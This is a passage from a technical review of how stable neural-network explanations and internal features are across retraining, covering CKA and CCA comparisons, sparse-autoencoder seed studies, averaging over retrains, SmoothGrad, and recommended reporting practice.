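| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 240 | 90.8% | 0.382 ± 0.004 | 0.341 ± 0.014 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 340 | 91.7% | 0.381 ± 0.012 | 0.374 ± 0.008 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 890 | 93.9% | 0.293 ± 0.012 | 0.357 ± 0.011 |

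Integrated Gradients attributions matched human ratings less well as the models grew, but KernelSHAP showed no steady trend. A lower match doesn't necessarily mean a worse explanation, because the annotators scored each word separately, while a larger model may be better at using context, such as recognising that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The smallest model may match the annotators more often because it depends more on individual words.

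The standard deviations measure variation in the score, not in the attributions. Two copies of BERT-base that each pick the annotators' top word in 29% of sentences could do so in entirely different sentences.

The models also differ in more than size. BERT-base has twelve layers and distinguishes capital letters, while the smaller models have four or eight layers, ignore capitals and were trained partly to imitate a larger model. Comparing the attributions of the five copies sentence by sentence would at least show whether the differences between runs grow or shrink across the four sizes.

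## Do larger models develop the same internal features on every run?

Wider image classifiers tend to develop more similar hidden layers across runs, but networks that are large for their dataset can contain layers that differ strongly between runs. Both findings matter for explanations that cite features inside a network, such as "the network chose 'car' because its wheel detector was active".

Input attributions score pixels or words, which are the same in every run, so only the scores can change. Explanations based on internal features require an extra check, because a hidden unit has no fixed counterpart in a retrained network. For example, researchers have to check that a second network has a wheel detector before they can ask whether it has the same influence as in the first.

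### How to compare hidden layers

Unit 17 in one network usually doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another, and reordering the units may not produce a one-to-one match. Suppose a layer has two units whose outputs in the first network, u and v, are uncorrelated across images and have equal variance. In the second network, the outputs are u + v and u − v. No unit in one network has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with a unit in the other. But both layers carry the same information, because half the sum of the second network's outputs is u and half their difference is v.

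Canonical correlation analysis can detect this. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer, chosen so that the two sums have the highest possible correlation over a set of inputs. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, both correlations are 1. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, average these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. They weighted the average because many directions kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off, which suggested that those directions were noise.

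Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inputs instead of units. For each network, one calculates the dot product between the layer's activations for every pair of images, then subtracts the row and column averages. If K and L are the resulting tables for two layers, then

CKA = K·L / (‖K‖‖L‖),

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is also 1 in the example.

The two measures can disagree because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two layers share nine directions with variance 1, but each has a tenth with variance 100 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. The plain average of the canonical correlations is 0.9, but CKA is only about 0.001. The weighted average that Morcos and colleagues use would be about 0.47 if each unit carried one direction.

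### Wider networks with more similar layers

Morcos and colleagues trained networks with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7, trained five networks from different initial weights at each size, and compared every pair. Representations were much more similar among the larger networks.

Morcos and colleagues compared 128 filters from the final convolutional layer at every network size. This was the whole layer in the smallest networks but a random sample of one filter in 28 in the largest. They note that this sampling should make the large networks look less similar than they are, so it can't explain the trend.

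The published layer sizes imply about 0.5 million parameters in the smallest networks and 380 million in the largest. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten classes give 500,000 target outputs, so the ratio of parameters to outputs rose from about 1 to about 760. Adding parameters well beyond the interpolation threshold didn't make this layer less repeatable. But the larger networks were also more accurate, and across pairs of networks, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the distance between representations. Wider networks may therefore learn more similar representations partly because they learn the task better.

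A second experiment shows that networks with the same ratio can differ in repeatability. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the true labels and five of identical architecture on the same randomly shuffled labels. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels were much less alike than those trained on true labels, and they differed from each other as much as from the true-label networks. Yet they produced nearly identical outputs on the training images, so they reached the same answers through different internal features.

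Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, explain why wide layers might converge. They treat the units of a layer as independent draws from one distribution. If unit i has incoming weights wᵢ and the layer has H units, the similarity of the layer's activations for inputs x and x′ is

(1/H) Σ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′),

where φ is the activation function. As H grows, this average approaches the same value for every seed, much as averaging makes the predictions of wide networks more repeatable. If two networks agree on this value for every pair of inputs, their activations can differ only by a rotation (or a reflection). In deeper layers, the weights must rotate along with the activations they receive.

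Guth and colleagues prove convergence for networks whose weights come from this model. They also report that the activations of image classifiers trained from different initial weights converge, up to a rotation, as width increases.

Individual units need not recur across runs, even if the layer as a whole converges. In the two-unit example, the second layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the first, but none of its units has the same function as a unit in the first. An explanation that refers to a specific unit could therefore fail in a retrained network. Guth and colleagues suggest defining a layer's learned features as the main directions in which its weights vary, because the weights of individual units are random.

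### Layers that differ with every seed

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found that some layers become less repeatable in large networks. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and used CKA to compare all the layers within each network. As the networks got wider or deeper, a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two-thirds of the network, developed almost identical representations. Nguyen and colleagues call this a block structure.

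They then compared networks trained from different initial weights. A 38-layer network of standard width had no block, and its layers resembled the corresponding layers in other runs. In wider and deeper networks, layers outside the block were still fairly similar between runs, but those inside it were very different.

The block arises because one direction accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations, and the following layers pass it on. CKA is then close to the squared alignment of the dominant directions, so a low value between two runs means these directions differ. The runs may still share weaker directions that barely affect CKA, as in the example with nine shared directions.

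The seed-specific layers may also matter less for predictions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer inside the block. Removing layers from the middle stage of networks with a block had little effect on test accuracy. An explanation that cited the dominant direction in those layers would still describe something specific to one run.

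### Width, or size relative to the data?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the block depends on a network's absolute size by keeping the architecture fixed and training on fewer images. Narrower networks then developed a block too, which suggests that the cause is size relative to the training data, not width alone.

However, that experiment compared layers within a network. The comparison between seeds used networks of different sizes, so it is an inference that shrinking the dataset would also make the layers less repeatable across seeds.

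The block can also appear at a parameter-to-output ratio below one. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and the block appeared there only in deeper networks, so Nguyen and colleagues added networks with 218 and 224 layers. By my count of the standard architecture, these have about 3.5 million parameters, which gives a ratio of only 0.7 but about 70 parameters per training image.

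The ratio of model size to data can't explain why the two studies of width disagree. Both used all of CIFAR-10, so the ratio rose with width in each. For the 38-layer ResNets, it rises from about 1.1 at standard width to about 110 at ten times that width, well within the range that Morcos and colleagues covered.

The choice of layers and measure is a more likely reason. Morcos and colleagues compared a single layer near the output, averaged each filter's activity over the whole image, and used a measure that gives weaker directions more weight than CKA does. The training procedures also differed. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary width and the number of images separately, then compare retrained networks with both measures at every layer.

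### Retraining the explainer

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers who study language models frequently use sparse autoencoders to look for more interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the full list of directions is called a dictionary. The common TopK design keeps only the k most active features for each input and adds up their directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity.

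In the seed studies that follow, researchers retrained the autoencoder but kept the network fixed. Any disagreement between runs therefore comes from the explainer, as does the random variation in LIME and sampled SHAP. These studies show how much a list of features depends on the autoencoder's seed, but they can't show whether a retrained network would have the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with about 131,000 features, shared only about 30% of them.

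Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with dictionaries of three sizes on about 90 million text embeddings from a Gemini model. Each embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that represents one text. At each size, they trained a second autoencoder with another seed and paired features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The last column below gives an upper bound on the average number of times each feature was active during training, calculated from their settings.

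| Features in dictionary | Active features per text (k) | Features matched | Share matched | Activations per feature in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% | 128 million |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 16 million |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 4 million |

Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine near 0.7, so these matches aren't due to chance. But they can be loose, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The rotated units in the two-unit example would narrowly count as matched.

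As the dictionary grew, the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856, although their share fell. Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of real features, starting with the most common. In support of this, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. In the larger dictionaries, common features were also much more likely than rare ones to keep having matches as dictionary size increased.

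### What else changes with dictionary size

The falling share of matches doesn't come from crossing the interpolation threshold. An autoencoder with F features has about 2F weights for each dimension of the activations, and n training examples give it n values to fit in each dimension, so its parameter-to-output ratio is about 2F/n. With 32,768 features and 90 million embeddings, the ratio is about 0.0007.

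The three dictionaries differed in more than size. All had the same number of training steps, so features in the largest one were active much less often during training. The largest also used twice as many features per text. Each percentage comes from a single pair of seeds, but the fall from 87.0% to 54.5% is probably too large to be due to the choice of seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effects of k and training length separately. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 96 saw the training data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at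 least 0.7 to that feature.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. About 52% were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Raising k from 32 to 64 cut the stable share from 62% to 52%. The increase in k may therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the drop that Peng and colleagues found at 32,768 features. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

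The design of the autoencoder mattered even more. An older type penalises the total activity of its features instead of fixing k. When it used about as many features per token as the main TopK model, only 0.3% of its features were unstable, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK model.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly rare and superficial. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and these mentioned a "substring", such as "Tor" at the start of a word, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable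 features to allow for their lower activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured all the unstable directions from one run. It captured the unstable directions from other runs almost as well, so these features are not just noise. Different autoencoders therefore seem to divide the same region of the activation space in different ways, as the two networks did with u and v.

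They reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 on nearly every run. The directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recoverable. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the training objective doesn't determine which set is learned.

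The subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features occupy, was about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for stable features. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

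The finding suggests that when a single feature doesn't recur across runs, an explanation should cite a group of related directions instead. A convincing description of a feature is not enough to show that the feature recurs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

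### From retrained explainers to retrained language models

Peng and colleagues also compared features from two networks, the Gemini model and the embedding model Nemotron. The networks' directions aren't comparable, so they matched features that were active on the same texts. With dictionaries of 131,072 features, about 11,000 (8%) had an activity correlation of at least 0.7. Some features therefore recur even across separately developed models, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of retraining or size.

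The PolyPythias language models, which were retrained at several sizes, offer a better test. The larger models' predictions converged more strongly across runs, but similar predictions don't guarantee similar features. Networks that memorised random labels, for example, made similar predictions on their training images without having similar features. Researchers could train autoencoders on every PolyPythias run and check whether the share of matching features rises with model size. They would need several autoencoders per run to separate differences between the language models from differences between the autoencoders.

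## What makes explanations more repeatable, and at what cost?

Averaging an attribution over several retrained networks is the most dependable way to make it more repeatable, but it multiplies the compute needed for training. Methods that need less compute change how one network learns or smooth its attributions, but they can reduce accuracy or detail. A repeatable explanation can still be wrong about the data.

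### Averaging over retrains

Averaging attributions over M independent retrains divides their variance by M, for the same reason that averaging over hidden units makes predictions less variable. The mean attribution stays the same while the standard deviation falls by a factor of √M, so the SNR is √M times that of one run.

The input gradients of the ResNet-18s that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette had an SNR of 0.59. Raising this to 3 would take an average over 26 networks, since (3/0.59)² = 25.9. Two such averages from separate sets of networks would have a typical cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.26 for two single networks. The returns diminish quickly, since doubling the SNR to 6 would take 104 networks.

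Widening one network could have the same effect if the attribution variance falls as 1/H, where H is the width, and the mean attribution stays the same. The network would have to be 26 times as wide. How many weights this adds depends on the network's depth, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows as H².

| Way to raise the SNR from 0.59 to 3 | Parameters to train, relative to one original network |
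|---|---|
| 26 separate networks | 26 times |
| One network with a single hidden layer, 26 times as wide | about 26 times |
| One deep network, 26 times as wide | up to about 676 times |

The computation needed for a pass through the data grows roughly in line with these figures. Averaging also requires weaker assumptions, since the runs only need to be independent. The 1/H rule roughly fitted Woerl and colleagues' small networks, but the larger standard architectures showed no such trend.

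An averaged attribution also has a clear meaning if the averaged model is the one in use. Laberge and colleagues explain that when an attribution method is linear in the model, averaging the attributions of several models gives the same result as explaining their average output. This holds for input gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values with a fixed background. A lender who scores applicants with the average of 26 networks can therefore give them the averaged explanation. If the lender uses only one of the networks, the averaged explanation may misdescribe that network's decisions.

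### When the average describes none of the models

Suppose half the retrained models give the attribution (1, 0) and half give (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which none of the models produces. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single run is 1, so averaging nine runs raises it to 3. The average looks reliable, but it doesn't show that each model uses only one feature.

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, proposes a way to detect such groups. The method trains a model many times and calculates the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature over the test set, which gives one list of scores per model. It scales the lists to the same length and sorts them into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each list with the nearest group average. It chooses the number of groups with the highest average silhouette. If a is a list's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance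 to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart.

The experiments cover logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees. One dataset describes 569 breast tumours. The other, COMPAS, describes about 7,200 criminal defendants, and the target is whether they reoffended within two years. For logistic regression, Bensmail trained 1,000 models on each of ten train-test splits per dataset and found two groups in every split. The silhouette scores were 0.76 to 0.82 for the tumours and 0.73 to 0.91 for the defendants, and accuracy was almost the same in both groups. In one tumour split, the groups had 663 and 337 models. One group relied mostly on cell size, while the other gave more weight to cell shape and variability. The average of all the explanations, which Bensmail calls a ghost explanation,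 fell between the groups, where there were few explanations.

These logistic regressions, however, differed from ordinary retrains because the training algorithm is deterministic. Within a split, only the regularisation strength C could change the result, and Bensmail varied it from 0.01 to 100. With C fixed at 1, all 1,000 runs fell into a single group. Models trained on the same split with the same C can't end up in different groups, yet Bensmail claims that they can, because both groups cover the whole range of C and have similar averages, mostly between 10 and 12. The average of C over the whole range is about 10.9, so the table may have paired the values of C with the wrong runs.

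It is also possible that the reported groups are not separate kinds of model. The procedure compares splits into two to eight groups and reports a single group only when the explanations are nearly identical. Points spread evenly along a straight line have an average silhouette of about 0.63 when k-means cuts the line in half, although there is no gap between the halves. The reported silhouettes are higher, but explanations could produce them just by bunching up at the two ends of the range of C.

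Random forests come closer to ordinary retraining, because the seed changes which examples and features each tree uses. On the tumour data, their explanations also fell into two dense groups within a single split. But Bensmail also varied the forests' settings, including the number and depth of the trees, so the groups may not come from the seed. The reported experiments didn't use neural networks, so they can't show whether retrained networks form distinct groups.

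Models from different groups may also disagree about individual cases. In one tumour split, Bensmail compared a typical logistic regression from each group. For one malignant tumour, the first gave a 72% probability of cancer and the second gave 4%. Their probabilities differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of about 171 test cases. The two models have similar overall accuracy, but their explanations are often explanations of different predictions.

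### Keeping only what the models agree on

Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements on which all good models agree, rather than averaging the models' explanations. Each statement gives either the sign of a feature's attribution or which of two features matters more. In their five-network example, averaging gave x₂ a score of 4.65 and x₁ a score of 3.90, although the two features play identical roles in the true function. The agreed statements rank both features above x₃ but do not rank one above the other. They omit x₄, which has no true effect, because the networks disagree about its sign.

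The main applications use types of model that let researchers check a large set of good models without training each one. For random forests, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees on Adult, a dataset of census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They considered every forest containing at least 798 of these trees. A forest's attribution for a feature is the average of its trees' attributions, so the lowest attribution that any of these forests can give the feature is the average of the 798 lowest tree attributions. If that average is positive, the feature's attribution is positive in every forest, meaning that the feature raises the prediction.

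Every forest in this set had an error of at most 17%, about three percentage points above the best. With 12 features, there are 12 possible statements about signs and 66 about pairs, or 78 per person. The forests agreed on 54% of them, about 42 per person on average. But any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so this is an easier test than comparing independently retrained forests.

In another application, Laberge and colleagues used kernel ridge regression to approximate the risk scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences to a 54-year-old white man with three. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher score. Among models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, race had a negative attribution in some, but age was the most important factor in all of them. This doesn't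 show how COMPAS itself treats race, because the approximation used only seven features and COMPAS uses 137.

Requiring unanimity prevents the circular rankings that majority rule can produce. If three models rank the features A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Unanimity may still seem too strict, since one dissenting model in a thousand is enough to remove a statement.

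The drawback is that the result depends on how many models one checks. If two features swap places in 2% of retrains, five retrains will all give the same order about 90% of the time, but 50 retrains will do so only about 36% of the time. Laberge and colleagues did not apply the full method to neural networks, whose sets of good models may be too large to estimate. They suggest instead training a few networks to be as different as possible.

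*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) applies similar caution to predictions. A selective ensemble returns the majority class only if a statistical test indicates that the majority is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With 20 networks, two classes and a two-sided test at the 5% level, at least 15 networks have to agree. The drawback is that some people get no automatic decision. Networks that agree on the class may also have different attributions, so the attributions need a separate check.

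### Changing how one model trains

Training choices that hardly affect accuracy can affect how much explanations change when the data change. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three tabular datasets. For each dataset, they then trained a second network on altered data, starting from the same initial weights. For a dataset on life expectancy, the first network used records from before 2012 and the second used all records. For a loan dataset and the Adult dataset, they added random noise to the training inputs.

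They varied the weight decay γ, which adds γ times the squared length of the weights to the loss. They also replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it:

softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β.

Its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β makes the curve gentler. A very large β gives almost exactly ReLU. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the two networks' input gradients on the life expectancy data.

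| Activation | Weight decay | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.001 | 0.076 |

The fall from 0.295 to 0.003 probably exaggerates the benefit, because weight decay shrinks weights, which tends to shrink gradients too. If every gradient shrank tenfold, the distance between two networks' gradients would also shrink tenfold, but their cosine similarity and their ranking of the features would stay the same. Meyer and colleagues also compared the signs and membership of the top five features, which don't depend on scale. These agreed more with stronger weight decay and smoother activations, so scale doesn't explain all of the improvement.

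Weight decay can also remove differences between seeds, because it pulls the weights towards zero even in directions that the data don't determine. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.001, each step of gradient descent shrinks the weights in those directions by 0.02%, so about 14% of their initial values still remain after 10,000 steps. Stronger weight decay works faster but may prevent the network from fitting real patterns.

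When new data arrive, continuing to train the old network changes it less than starting again. With ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters moved by 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining. The change in gradients differed much less between the two methods, at 0.122 and 0.150. On the loan data, gradients were also more stable with a lower learning rate, larger batches and fewer passes through the data. Meyer and colleagues suggest that these choices give the two networks less opportunity to move apart. But two networks that start from the same weights and learn little will agree because they have barely moved from those weights, whatever the data. The networks in every comparison shared their initial weights, so the results also can't show how well these choices work across seeds.

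Another option is to average a network's weights over training, which Madhyastha and Jain proposed in 2019 to make models less sensitive to the seed. This takes little extra computation because it needs only one run. It can reduce the noise from the order of the data, but not always the effect of the initial weights. In the earlier two-weight model, the difference between the weights stays constant during training, so averaging each weight over the run leaves that difference unchanged.

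Averaging the weights of separately trained linear models is the same as averaging their predictions. In networks with hidden layers, a unit in one run doesn't correspond to the unit in the same position in another, so averaging the weights may produce a network that behaves unlike any of the originals. Averaging the outputs or the attributions avoids this problem.

### Smoothing the attributions

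SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it can remove differences that come from small, rapid variations in a model's output. In the earlier example, adding the ripple 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to the model x₁ + x₂ changed the gradient at (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (11, −9). Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each input multiplies the ripple's contribution by exp(−1,000,000σ²). The averaged gradient is about (4.7, −2.7) with σ = 0.001 and almost exactly (1, 1) with σ = 0.003.

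Smoothing can't make two models' explanations agree when the models differ on a larger scale. For example, linear models with weights (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) each have a constant gradient, so averaging over nearby inputs leaves the two gradients as different as before.

Meyer and colleagues found that SmoothGrad explanations were much more repeatable than plain gradients on the loan data. The original and retrained networks had the same top five features, with the same signs, for only 1% of test cases with plain gradients, compared with 90% with SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP reached 7% and 9%. On a more lenient measure, the average share of the top five features that matched in identity and sign, plain gradients reached 55% and SmoothGrad 94%.

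The cost is that a smoothed map can be less faithful to the network. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, derive upper limits on both effects. They measure instability by how much a saliency map's expected distance from the average map can change when one training example is replaced by another, and infidelity by the distance between the smoothed map and the original one. For an input with m pixels, the limit on infidelity is proportional to σ√m. The limit on instability is proportional to

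σ^(−1/(q + 1)),

where q is larger when the training loss curves more sharply or the training steps are bigger. If q is 1, doubling the noise lowers the limit on instability by 29% but doubles the limit on infidelity. These are worst-case limits, so the actual trade-off may be better.

Ye and Farnia illustrate the trade-off between stability and fidelity with networks trained on two separate parts of ImageNet. For the same test image, the smoothed maps from the two networks were much more alike than the plain gradient maps were, but the smoothed maps could differ considerably from the plain ones. They suggest putting fidelity first when the goal is to find out why a network made a mistake, and stability first when the goal is to learn about the data.

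### Stable explanations can be wrong

Greater stability doesn't always help a researcher learn about the data, because a method can reduce variance without adding information about the true relationship. The earlier two-weight model, with its single training example and true weights of (2, 0), is an example.

| Method | Attribution at (1, 1) | Varies with the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial weights (0.5, −0.1) in every run | (1.3, 0.7) | No |
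| Ridge penalty of 0.1 | (0.95, 0.95) | No |
| Average over very many random initialisations centred on zero | (1, 1) | Hardly |
| True weights | (2, 0) | |

All three methods give a repeatable attribution, but they also credit a feature that does nothing. Fixing the initial weights is the least defensible, because it only hides the effect of an arbitrary choice. The other two replace that choice with a preference for small or evenly shared weights. This preference may be reasonable when there is no other basis for choosing, but the data don't support it over the alternatives.

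More informative data would solve the problem. Adding the example (1, 0) with a target of 2 forces the first weight to be 2 and the second to be 0, whatever the seed. Collecting such data can be expensive or impossible, for instance when two measurements of a tumour always rise together. In that case, the two measurements should be credited jointly.

Repeatability is still a useful test, because an attribution that changes with the seed can't be a reliable guide to the data. But passing the test doesn't show that an attribution is reliable, so researchers can also test a method on artificial data with a known answer, as Laberge and colleagues did, or run an experiment that changes only one feature.

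### What a study should report

With more retrains, a study can detect rarer explanations and estimate variation more accurately. If an explanation appears in 10% of runs, a study with five retrains has a 59% chance of missing it, compared with 4% for a study with 30. If scores are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation of an attribution has a typical error of about 35% with five retrains and 13% with 30.

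Readers also need to know whether the initial weights, data order, training sample or hyperparameters changed between runs, and whether the explainer used the same random samples each time. Otherwise, they could easily mistake the effect of varying the regularisation parameter C in a logistic regression for an effect of retraining, or assume that networks with shared initial weights would agree just as closely if those weights differed.

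A mean attribution should be reported with its spread, and preferably with the individual attributions, because one broad group and two narrow ones can have the same standard deviation. Measures that ignore scale, such as cosine similarity, help to show whether the explanations agree or have just become smaller.

Few of these studies state the size of the model relative to the data. Meyer and colleagues used networks with about 11,000 parameters, for a parameter-to-output ratio of roughly 4 for life expectancy, 1.2 for loans and 0.3 for Adult. Explanations were most stable on Adult, but that dataset had only six features, so any two lists of the top five had to share at least four. Readers could separate these effects if a study reported the number of parameters, training examples, outputs and input features, along with the training accuracy.
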